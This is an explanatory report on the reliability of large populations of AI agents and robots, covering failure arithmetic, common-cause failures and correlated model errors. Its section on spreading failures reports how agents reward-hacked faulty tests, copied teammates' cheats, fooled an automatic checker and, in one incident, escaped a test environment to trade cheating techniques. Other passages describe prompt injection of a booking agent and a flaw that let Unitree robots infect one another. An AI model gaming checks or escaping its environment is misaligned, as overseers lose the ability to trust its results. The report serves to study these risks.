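# Trust and Reliability Mechanisms for Large Populations of AI Agents and Robots

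## What AI agents and robots are, how many there are, and what trusting them means

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with little step-by-step human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent acts through tools such as a web browser, a payment service or the motors of a robot. Tens of millions of agents already work in software, and market researchers expect billions by 2030. Far fewer control machines, but those can injure people. Nobody can watch every agent at work, so people who depend on agents need other reasons to trust them: test results, safeguards in the machine itself, proof of who runs an agent and what it may do, a plan for breakdowns, and someone responsible for any damage. Aviation, factory machinery and payment cards have long had such arrangements, but they are harder to apply to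 agents because an agent's behaviour comes from training and isn't written in advance by an engineer.

### Agents in software and agents in machines

A user might ask an AI agent to book a train to Lyon on Friday and a hotel near the station for under 300 euros. The agent's model searches, compares options, fills in the forms, pays with a stored card and, if the hotel is full, tries another. The user sets the goal and the limit, and the model chooses every step in between. A standing order that pays the rent each month also moves money without supervision, but it is ordinary automation because no model chooses anything. The research company Gartner (2025) similarly describes AI agents as perceiving, making decisions, taking actions and achieving goals in digital or physical environments. How much direction a system can need and still count as an agent is a matter of degree. A system that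 needs the user's approval for each payment is still an agent, though a less independent one, while a system that needs approval for each click is closer to a typing aid.

An embodied agent is an AI agent that acts through a physical machine, such as a robot, drone or driverless car. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) imagine a care home in 2036 where a resident tells a humanoid robot to bring water for some pills. The robot has to find a glass, fill it, carry it down a busy corridor and put it into an unsteady hand. As with the booking, one short request leads to many steps, and a model picks them. Humanoids today often need a human operator, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). A robot is not an embodied agent while a worker steers it from another room, but it becomes one when the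 worker hands control to a model.

An agent usually picks its next step with a learned policy, a trained model that turns what the agent perceives into an action. For a robot, the input is typically a camera image, readings from the joints and an instruction in words, and the output is a small movement. The robot moves, observes the result and repeats the loop, often many times a second. For the booking agent, the input is the content of a web page and the output is a click or a line of text. An article in the Hindustan Times describes how engineers used to steer robots remotely or program each motion by hand, but can now give a robot a goal and let it act on its own. Even Astra, a language model that OpenAI did not design for the physical world, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm.

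The drawback of this freedom is that no line of code contains the rule "do not squeeze the glass", so nobody can look the rule up or check that it always holds. A policy's performance depends heavily on how closely the situation resembles its training. Zhao Yuli, an executive at the robot maker Galbot, says in Computer Weekly's *Embodied AI steps out of the lab but scaling challenges remain* that robots perform well in known or partly structured places and struggle in unfamiliar ones.

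A fleet is a set of agents or machines that one operator runs, usually on the same software. Driverless taxis are the standard physical example. The International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of its yearly report on electric cars, describes centralised fleets that each keep to an area such as one city, while the operator monitors the cars and improves them through software updates. Software fleets may grow much larger. Gartner expects a big company to go from about 15 agents in 2025 to as many as 150,000 by 2028, according to InfoCom's *Η Gartner βλέπει εκρηκτική αύξηση των AI agents στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026). The Gartner analyst Max Goss does not expect full autonomy within two years, and thinks people will stay involved for reasons of security and governance. A million robot vacuum cleaners in a million homes are not a fleet, because each household runs its own, but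 they could still all fail at once if the maker can send them the same faulty update.

### How many there are

Counts of software agents differ largely because people mean different things by "one agent". The market-research firm IDC counts active agents. It estimates that there were 28.6 million worldwide in 2025 and expects 79.4 million in 2026 and 2.216 billion in 2030, according to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个* (2026). The number would therefore grow about 2.8 times in 2026 and then about 2.3 times a year until 2030. The figures come from a preview of an IDC report on "daily active agents", a measure of how many agents do useful work in business processes each day. This measure is more informative than a count of all the agents that somebody once set up, but it calls for some caution because Baidu's founder proposed it and Baidu sells agents.

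Gartner's forecast uses a looser count. It expects people, companies and governments to have created more than 10 billion autonomous agents by the end of 2030, according to IT-Online's *These are Gartner’s top strategic predictions* (2026). That total would presumably include an agent that someone sets up to claim one benefit and never runs again. It is easily confused with Gartner's figure for "machine customers", which is three billion in 2025, growing to eight billion by 2030. Machine customers include any connected machine that can buy things, even cars, household appliances and factory equipment, and many of them need no AI model.

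In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI how many agents the supply of AI chips could support. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the part that limits AI chip production, for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many top-end processors the industry could make. They then multiplied by the number of agents that one processor can run at once. The result is tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. An agent in this calculation is one session that runs around the clock. The estimate measures capacity, and building delays could hold some of it back. Li and Bye regard demand as the main uncertainty, since there may be more hardware than work for it.

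The difference in units matters because a personal agent that works ten minutes a day takes up only 1/144 of a continuous session. At that rate, Gartner's 10 billion agents would fill about 70 million sessions, which the hardware in Epoch's estimate could plausibly run. Forecasts in the billions are therefore arithmetically possible, but they are for 2030. IDC's estimate for 2026 is still in the tens of millions.

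Robots are far fewer, and the best-known figure covers machines that mostly are not agents. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that factories had about 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, after installing more than 600,000 that year. The federation estimates the working stock from sales data it collects from nearly all suppliers, as its *World Robotics Industrial Robots* explains. Rachman and colleagues point out that most deployed robots are single-purpose units that repeatedly spray-paint cars or assemble circuit boards. The federation forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, so even if factories scrapped nothing, the stock would reach only around eight million by the end of 2029.

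Outside factories, suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, mainly for moving goods, and 34.2 million consumer robots, mostly for household use. The federation counted only sales by a sample of 238 suppliers, so the real totals are probably higher.

Humanoids attract the most attention and are the hardest robots to count. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of about 82,000 shipments in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. Bank of America expects 90,000, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a projection of 60,000 and a count of 19,100 for the first half of the year. To reach 82,000, makers would have to ship more than three times as many in the second half as in the first, so 60,000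 looks more plausible. Forecasts for 2030 differ even more, at 500,000 and 1.2 million.

Shipped humanoids are also not always put to work. Of the roughly 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, many went to research institutions or to companies that wanted data for training AI models, the federation's secretary general told reporters. The evidence for the first half of 2026 conflicts. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, while the research firm Counterpoint, cited in the Hindustan Times, puts entertainment, data collection and research at more than 60%. Both figures can be right only if "commercial" includes uses such as dancing in shopping centres.

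Driverless taxis are the clearest example of embodied agents in daily service. The IEA counted 8,000 of them in around 20 cities after the fleet more than doubled in 2025. By autumn 2026 Waymo alone had about 4,000 in 15 American cities, providing half a million paid rides a week, according to Lautier's *Robotaxis : Waymo grossit à toute allure, mais l'Europe doit encore patienter* (2026). The Chinese operator Pony.ai had 2,768 at the end of September, according to wallstreet-online's *75 % mehr Umsatz*. With Baidu, WeRide and Tesla included, a fair guess at the world total is somewhat above 10,000. Texas listed 1,302 Tesla robotaxis and 1,297 Waymo robotaxis on 11 November 2026, but Tesla Mag's *Robotaxi au Texas : Tesla passe devant Waymo* (2026) warns that a registered car may not be in service and that the register does not show whether a safety person rides along.

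The figure of "billions" is a forecast, mainly about software agents. Rachman and colleagues call the talk of billions of robots wildly speculative. The gap exists because adding a robot costs more than adding a software agent. Copying an agent takes only computing time. Every robot needs hardware, maintenance and a supply chain, as Suthen Thomas Paradatheth of the ride-hailing company Grab told a conference audience, according to Computer Weekly.

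### What trusting them means

Trust is a person's or organisation's decision to rely on a system. Trustworthiness is the set of properties, in the system and the people who run it, that make that decision right. Either can exist without the other. One traveller might give a booking agent their card because it writes fluent, confident English, which is no evidence that it handles money carefully. Another might refuse a driverless taxi with a good safety record. Trustworthiness also depends on the task, so an agent fit to spend 300 euros on a hotel may be unfit to manage a pension.

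Reliability is the probability that a system does what the job requires, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. A reliability figure means little without those details. A drinks robot that is "99% reliable" might complete 99 of 100 trips down an empty corridor but far fewer when the corridor is crowded at lunchtime. Even with a true 99% success rate, 10,000 trips a day would produce about 100 failures.

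Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. It differs from reliability, though people often treat the two as the same. Suppose a resident of the care home has a swallowing disorder, so staff thicken every drink. The robot's specification is to bring what residents ask for. When this resident asks for water, the robot brings plain water to the right room, without a spill, every time. It is perfectly reliable, but each delivery could choke the resident. More testing against the same specification would never find the fault, because the fault is in the specification. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that in many accidents every component works as its designers intended. A robot can also be safe but unreliable. One that halts whenever anyone comes within two metres may deliver only one drink in three and hurt nobody, provided that staff notice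 the missing drinks.

Security is a system's ability to behave as intended while someone is trying to subvert it. The booking agent might succeed in thousands of tests on honest websites, then meet a page with a hidden instruction to send the card number elsewhere. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The test score would be accurate for honest websites but would not measure resistance to such attacks. Other attacks can succeed even if the system answers every request correctly. IT-Online reports that Gartner predicts 80% of organisations with public-facing AI will have suffered "cost exhaustion" attacks by 2030, in which outsiders run up the owner's bill through excessive use.

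A population of agents can also cause problems that no single agent causes. Gartner's figure of 10 billion agents is part of a prediction that agents will find public benefits their users qualify for, apply for them with hardly any effort, and overwhelm government offices with the volume, even though each application may be honest and correct.

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), a classic review of research on how people use automatic systems, John Lee and Katrina See treat trust as an attitude that guides reliance. They call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so a person who rightly expects little of a bad agent has calibrated trust. Too much trust leads to misuse. In one of their cases, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept following an automated navigation system after it had lost its satellite signal, until the ship ran aground. Too little trust leads to disuse,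 as when care staff fetch every glass themselves after a robot spills one.

Lee and See add two refinements that matter for learned policies. Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in ability. If a robot is nearly perfect in the corridor and poor in the kitchen, a nurse who gives it 90% confidence everywhere is right on average but trusts it too little in the corridor and too much in the kitchen. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system, or to its state at a particular moment. An overnight software update can change a robot that staff have known for a year, and their trust will still be based on the old version.

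Impressive demonstrations make it harder to calibrate trust. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, describes a "blind gymnast" problem, according to the Hindustan Times. A robot that has practised in simulation performs a routine superbly until an unexpected kerb or small child gets in the way. An onlooker who sees the routine infers that the robot also has good judgement. People correct such mistakes about a human colleague over months of working together. They can't do that with thousands of agents that they meet only once each, so they have to calibrate their trust using evidence that other people have gathered.

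### What a body changes

A robot's mistakes are generally harder to undo than a software agent's. When a booking agent gets a date wrong, the traveller can often cancel or claim a refund, and the bank's records show what happened. When a care robot spills hot coffee on a resident, nobody can undo the burn. Software agents can also do permanent harm, for example by deleting the only copy of a database or sending a private file to a stranger. But engineers can add a waiting period, a spare copy or an undo step to most digital actions, and none of these can reverse an injury such as a broken hip. Stopping partway through a task can also cause harm when the agent is a robot. A booking agent that halts usually leaves a half-filled form, while a robot that cuts its power while carrying a tray may drop it.

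The traveller also chose the agent and accepted its terms, but a grandchild visiting the care home or a pedestrian crossing in front of a driverless taxi did neither. Bystanders cannot judge how far to trust a machine they have never seen, and the owner's consent does not cover them. The problem is worse with strong robots, because one strong enough for hard physical labour is probably a danger to people nearby. Designers can weaken the robot or keep people away from it, but either choice gives up some of the work it was bought to do.

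Finally, repairing a robot requires someone on site. An operator can restart a stuck software agent from a clean copy in seconds and withdraw a bad version everywhere at once, but a robot with a snapped cable has to wait for a technician with the right part. Robot fleets are also harder to update than cloud software, as Paradatheth points out, especially when the new version needs new sensors. Wear is the underlying problem. The robot maker Reflex wants the wires in its machines to survive at least 20 million bends, which a wire bending every five seconds around the clock would reach in a little over three years. A copy of the booking agent does not wear out, though the model behind it or the websites it visits may change. The drinks robot's joints and wires age with use, so a reliability figure from new machines goes out of date even if nobody changes the software.

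## How failures add up, coincide and spread in a large population

Suppose a company runs a thousand drinks robots in care homes. If a wire snaps in one robot and it stops, the other 999 keep working. Engineers call two failures independent when one does not change the chance of the other, as with snapped wires in robots in different towns. If all thousand robots halt at once because the software they installed overnight cannot handle the new date, that is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or event makes many units fail together. A failure can also start in one unit and spread to others through contact between them. If one robot records in a shared map that the quickest way to the kitchen is through a locked fire door, every robot that reads the map may end up at that door.

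The company can't tell from a yearly failure rate which of these patterns it has, and each pattern requires different precautions. Independent failures require spare parts and technicians. Variety in the fleet limits common-cause failures, and barriers between units stop a failure from spreading.

### Independent failures and the arithmetic of scale

If failures are independent, two calculations answer most questions. The expected number of failures is the number of actions times the failure rate. The chance that a long task succeeds is the chance that one step succeeds, raised to the power of the number of steps.

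Rachman and colleagues use the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right. Suppose those movements make up 100 errands of 100 movements each. The chance that an errand contains no mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so on an average day about 63 of the 100 errands contain at least one mistake. At 99.9% reliability per movement, about 90 errands would have no mistakes. For 99 of the 100 errands to have none, the robot would have to get about 9,999 of every 10,000 movements right.

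Real agents often do better than this because they can notice and repair mistakes. A robot that misses the tap can reach again. If the 99% robot repairs half of its mistakes, 61% of its errands succeed. If it repairs nine in ten, 90% succeed, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes. Mistakes also bunch together. If all 100 of the day's mistakes happen in ten errands through a crowded lunchtime corridor, the other 90 errands have no mistakes, even though the robot is still 99% reliable per movement.

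The same multiplication works for a population. If a billion agents each take 100 actions a day and one action in a million fails, there are 100,000 failures a day. People often conclude from this kind of calculation that rare failures happen daily in a large enough population. This assumes that every action has some chance of failing, that the population takes an enormous number of actions, that the failures are scattered over time, and that they matter.

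The premise that some chance of failure always remains is hard to dispute for learned policies, because nobody can check every input in advance. If anything, a failure rate of one in a million is optimistic. At the 99% success rate in the robot example, a billion agents would fail a billion times a day. The number of actions is a forecast, but failures would be common even with far fewer agents. With IDC's estimate of 79.4 million active agents in 2026, a one-in-a-million failure rate would produce about 8,000 failures a day at the same number of actions per agent.

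Multiplying the number of actions by the failure rate gives the correct average number of failures, whether or not the failures are independent. But an average of 100,000 failures a day could also result from years with almost none, followed by one day with an enormous number. Failures will occur at a steady daily rate only if most of them are unrelated.

The weakest premise is that the failures matter, because actions differ so much in what can go wrong. Suppose 99 in 100 of the 100,000 daily failures are trivial, such as a repeated search or a badly formatted table. That leaves 1,000 a day that cost somebody money or worse. If owners catch or reverse nine in ten of those, 100 remain. The estimate should also account for the mistakes made by whatever the agents replace. If human clerks make a serious mistake once in 10,000 bookings and an agent does so once in a million, giving the bookings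 to agents removes 99% of the serious mistakes. But agents also take actions that nobody took before, and failures in those actions add to the total.

These discounts have limits. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in AI-controlled machines, warns that a high average success rate can hide rare but severe failures. A check that runs on the same model as the agent may also miss exactly the mistakes the agent makes. Even very improbable failures can occur in a population this large. A billion agents taking 100 actions a day take 36.5 trillion actions a year, so a catastrophic failure would have to be rarer than one in 36.5 trillion actions to happen less than once a year on average. Scale is therefore a good reason to staff a complaints desk every day of the year. Whether it is also a reason for alarm depends on how severe the worst failures are, which the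 average success rate does not measure.

### Common-cause failures

If a million robots each fail on one day in a thousand, and their failures are independent, about 1,000 fail every day. The daily count hardly ever falls below 900 or rises above 1,100. If a single shared fault causes every failure, the average is still 1,000 a day, but all million robots fail together, on average about once every three years, and none fail on the other days.

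Two hundred technicians who each fix five robots a day can keep up with the independent failures indefinitely, but they would need 1,000 days to repair a million robots that failed together. A care home that loses its robot to an independent failure can borrow one from a nearby home, but after a common-cause failure the nearby home has lost its robot too. The fleet whose robots all fail together also looks more reliable for most of its life. Someone who watches it for a year has a 69% chance of seeing no failure.

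Reliability engineers have studied the problem since the 1970s, especially in nuclear power. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen separate the root cause of such a failure from its coupling factor, which is whatever the units share that exposes them all to the cause. In the care homes, the date bug is the root cause and the shared software is the coupling factor. Rausand and Lundteigen also list shared hardware, installation staff, procedures and location as coupling factors. A typical fleet has nearly all of these. Units that look separate can also depend on one power supply or one communication link, and driverless taxis in Wuhan and San Francisco have already stopped in large groups.

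Common-cause failures can be sudden, or they can build up as a shared stress wears units down. If a company buys robots on the same day and works them equally hard, their wires will wear out at about the same time, so a fleet with few failures in its first three years could have many in its fourth.

Common causes also weaken redundancy, which means fitting two of a part in case one fails. Suppose a robot has two brakes, either of which can stop it, and each fails with probability *q* = 0.001 on any given occasion. If the brakes fail independently, both fail on the same occasion with probability *q*², or one in a million.

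K. N. Fleming introduced the usual correction, the beta-factor model, in 1975. Beta (β) is the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause affecting all the units. The chance that one brake fails then splits into a shared part, β*q*, and a part that belongs to that brake alone, (1−β)*q*. The robot loses both brakes if the shared cause strikes, or if each brake happens to fail for its own reason. Adding the two gives:

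**β*q* + ((1−β)*q*)²**

With β = 0.1, the shared part is 0.0001 and the squared part is 0.00000081, for a total of about one in 9,900. This is roughly a hundred times *q*². More than 99% of the total comes from the shared part, even though only a tenth of each brake's failures have a shared cause.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Chance that both brakes fail |
|---|---|
| 0 (fully independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
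| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 (every failure shared) | 1 in 1,000 |

A third identical brake would hardly help. The squared part would be cubed and become negligible, but the shared part would stay at 0.0001. Rausand and Lundteigen point out that the model assumes every common-cause event disables all the units. That is pessimistic for a large group, where a shared fault might disable only some of them. Still, the model shows that effort should go into reducing shared failures. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the pair of brakes about nine times safer, while adding a third makes it about 1% safer.

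Estimates of β have tended to be too low. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, has a 37-question checklist that gives values of 0.5% to 5% for the logic units of a safety system and 1% to 10% for its sensors and for end devices such as valves. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and arrived at values of 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's own data handbook. In certain groups of equipment, some installations had no common-cause failures and others had many, so even a good average may be wrong for a particular site.

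None of these values would be safe to use for two copies of a learned policy. If both brakes wait for a command from the same model, and the model does not recognise a child sitting on the floor, neither brake engages. For that kind of failure β is 1, and the second brake adds no protection. A separate sensor that triggers a brake whenever something is too close, regardless of the model's output, would remove much of the coupling. Across a fleet, the operator can send an update to a few robots first, or keep some on an older version, but each extra version needs its own tests and security fixes. Rausand and Lundteigen note that some industries avoid diversity because it complicates maintenance and gives people more chances to make mistakes.

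### Whether separately written programs fail separately

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by different people to do the same job would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and the majority answer is used. If three programs fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at the same time.

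In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. A separate, heavily tested program supplied the right answers.

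Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, by the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. One part of the task was to tell whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Students at different universities shared some faults, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that different programmers tend to make mistakes there. Because they had studied one small program, written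 mostly by people with little professional experience, they concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts.

Forty years later, the experiment is easy to repeat because AI can write the versions. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents from five systems, running 23 models and writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. In a million tests, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, against the 115 expected if they failed independently. Most of the failures came from checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is huge, although a much smaller one would cover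 them.

Ron and colleagues also tried every possible trio of programs with a majority vote, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. They call this strong evidence for the method. However, one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the 387. Without it, the single-program average is about 173, and the improvement is modest. Voting works well when one program is bad but much less well when programs share a mistake. The worst trios still failed on 419 tests, because at least two of their members were wrong on each of them.

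*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Failures coincided even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed value, where a backup would be most useful.

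### Whether different AI models make the same errors

Evidence so far suggests that companies can't count on agents from different developers to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against the one third expected by chance. On a second set of questions with more options, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

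Models from the same company agreed more. But accurate models also made more similar errors than weak ones, even across different companies and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same finding, and harder questions explained little of it. Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys, since two good models will both "miss" a question whose official answer is wrong, but that probably can't account for a gap this large.

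When agents tend to make the same errors, a group of them is equivalent to a smaller number of independent agents. If *n* agents have errors with an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the group is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent agents. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a simulated betting market in which ten agents forecast the answers to questions. When all ten ran on the same model, their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent working alone.

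Models from different developers still tend to make similar errors, so mixing them helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, so by the same formula the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Among human forecasters the correlation is usually between 0.1 and 0.3, which makes three people equivalent to roughly two independent forecasters.

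*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but a user would have no way of telling which one. The vote's shortfall in law is consistent with voting raising the average for code, because a vote usually beats a typical member of the group but can do worse than a strong member when weaker ones share the same wrong idea.

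These experiments tested models on exam questions, forecasts and short programs, and many of those models are no longer the strongest. They did not measure whether robots with different policies misjudge the same wet floor. Until someone measures this, an operator who buys two models to guard against common-cause failures should assume a high β for mistakes of judgement. Using two different models still protects against other common causes, such as one supplier's outage.

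### Failures that pass from agent to agent

In a common-cause failure, each unit would have failed even if the others had not, whereas a spreading failure reaches a healthy agent only through contact with a failing one. How far it spreads depends on *R*, the average number of other agents that each failing agent affects. If *R* stays below 1, the failure dies out, and one initial case leads to an average of 1 / (1 − *R*) cases in total, which is two at *R* = 0.5 and ten at *R* = 0.9. If *R* stays above 1, the failure grows until no agents are left for it to reach. If the number of new cases doubles at every step, it passes a million after twenty steps.

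In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured this kind of contagion among software agents. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how work is checked in order to pass. Vaid ran 17 experiments, writing down the design and predictions of each before it started. The experiments included about 12,000 separate agents, or 20,111 if each agent is counted once for every round it worked.

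Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task as specified. An honest agent submitted correct code that failed the test, or reported the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had marked each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

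When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record held anything to copy. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and without that sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

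The cheating then spread, and 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. The cheats in that experiment arose on their own, so the teams that had them may have been working on problems where cheating was more likely. Later experiments ruled out this explanation by planting a cheat in the record. In one of them, 81 of 84 agents copied it.

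Rejecting the cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated anyway. Agents can still learn how to pass from a rejected cheat. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest agent in the team chat worked far better if it came before the cheat had official approval. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted.

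Vaid tested a larger population by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. In the first round after the planted cheat appeared, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds instead of 30%.

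Cheating did not always carry over to a new problem. Among agents still in the same conversation, those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, most of the difference disappeared. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. So cheating seems to spread mainly through what agents can currently read, and clearing the shared record may do much to stop it, though Vaid has not yet tested that.

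The 94% figure is a poor guide to how often real agents will copy one another. Most of the experiments used a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The cheat also spread among the other OpenAI models, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was also a programming problem that an honest agent could not pass, and most jobs are not like that. The experiments are still good evidence that testing a model on its own can miss how it behaves in a team, since Luna looked fairly honest alone but cheated almost every time after it saw an accepted cheat.

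Other evidence supports this but has the same gaps. The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* reports on a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical conjectures. A few agents found a way to fool the automatic checker within an hour and passed it on through a shared library and direct messages. Other agents used the same channels to expose fraudulent proofs and warn their peers. The article also describes a separate incident in which OpenAI-linked agents escaped their test environment and traded cheating techniques in improvised chat rooms. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly cheating spread in that case, since the agents probably found the message board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

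### Robots that could infect one another

Robots can also pass on a fault by radio. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree, one of the largest makers of such robots. The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a new robot on their Wi-Fi network. A person within range could use it to take full control of the robot, and malicious software on that robot could then take over other Unitree robots nearby without further human help. The researchers did not claim that an outbreak had happened.

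They had first written to Unitree in May. By their account, the company stopped answering in July, and they then went public. After the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to customers soon.

Ordinary precautions would have prevented most of this. The affected robots all relied on the same built-in secret key, so anyone who extracted it from one robot could use it on the rest. If every robot had had its own key, a break-in would have been limited to one machine. The robots could also have required the owner to press a physical button before they accepted new settings, and could have switched off the setup connection afterwards. Properly checking the incoming settings before using them would have removed the flaw itself. A security team that responded to reports could have delivered a fix before the flaw became public.

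The case combines a common cause with spreading. The shared key made every robot vulnerable in the same way, and the Bluetooth link let one robot infect the next. Bluetooth's short range would have slowed an infection between distant homes, but not among fifty robots in one warehouse hall. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and fewer with cybersecurity risks like this one.

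### Why an attacker defeats averages

A failure rate is an average over the situations a system normally encounters. If a booking agent mishandles one web page in a million, it will rarely fail when it encounters pages more or less at random, but an attacker can look for a page it mishandles and send the agent there every time.

The missile programs show how much a failure rate can depend on who picks the inputs. A typical faulty program in the experiment by Ron and colleagues failed on a few hundred of a million random tests, a success rate of well over 99.9%. Someone who knew about the mistake with the circles could choose three points that trigger it, and the same program would fail every test that person chose. More random testing would have confirmed the high success rate without making the program any less vulnerable to such inputs.

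Small failure rates add up for filters too. Suppose a filter stops 99% of the hidden instructions that attackers plant in web pages. An attacker who makes 100 different attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and with 300 attempts the chance is 95%. If the attacker can buy the same agent and practise on it in private, none of the failed attempts will raise an alarm.

Attackers also have more to gain from a larger population. If it costs 50,000 euros to find a trick that steals one euro from each agent, using it against a thousand agents loses money, but using it against a million identical ones earns 950,000 euros. A small population may be safe only because it isn't worth attacking, and it can lose that protection as it grows, even if its software stays the same.

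Redundancy is also weaker under attack. To defeat a majority vote, an attacker looks for inputs on which most of the voters fail, and the more errors the models share, the more such inputs there are. Attackers can also choose when to strike, such as on a public holiday when few technicians are at work, and can target the agents with the most valuable permissions or the software that a whole fleet trusts.

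So an operator can't estimate expected damage by multiplying the number of agents by a failure rate measured without attackers. It is more useful to know how much effort a successful attack takes and how many units it reaches. In the Unitree case, a separate key for each robot would have made attacking many robots harder and limited the reach of each success, because an attacker would have had to start again with every machine.

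## How much testing shows that an agent is reliable

A care home considering a drinks robot needs to check that the robot meets its specification (verification) and that the specification suits the home (validation). If the specification is to bring residents what they ask for, a robot passes verification when it brings plain water to a resident with a swallowing disorder who asked for it. It fails validation because plain water can be unsafe for that resident, as a nurse who knows them would recognize.

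Verification works best when the specification covers every case. The specification for a standing order might be "pay 800 euros on the first of each month, or on the next working day if the bank is closed", and a tester can check every date for the next ten years. A learned policy rarely has a specification like that, because developers train a model when they can't write the rules down. To specify "hand the glass to the resident", they would have to define which camera images show a hand that is ready to take a glass, for all hands, sleeves and lighting. Engineers can specify and verify parts of the job, such as a maximum grip force or a top speed near people, but they can describe the rest only in ordinary words.

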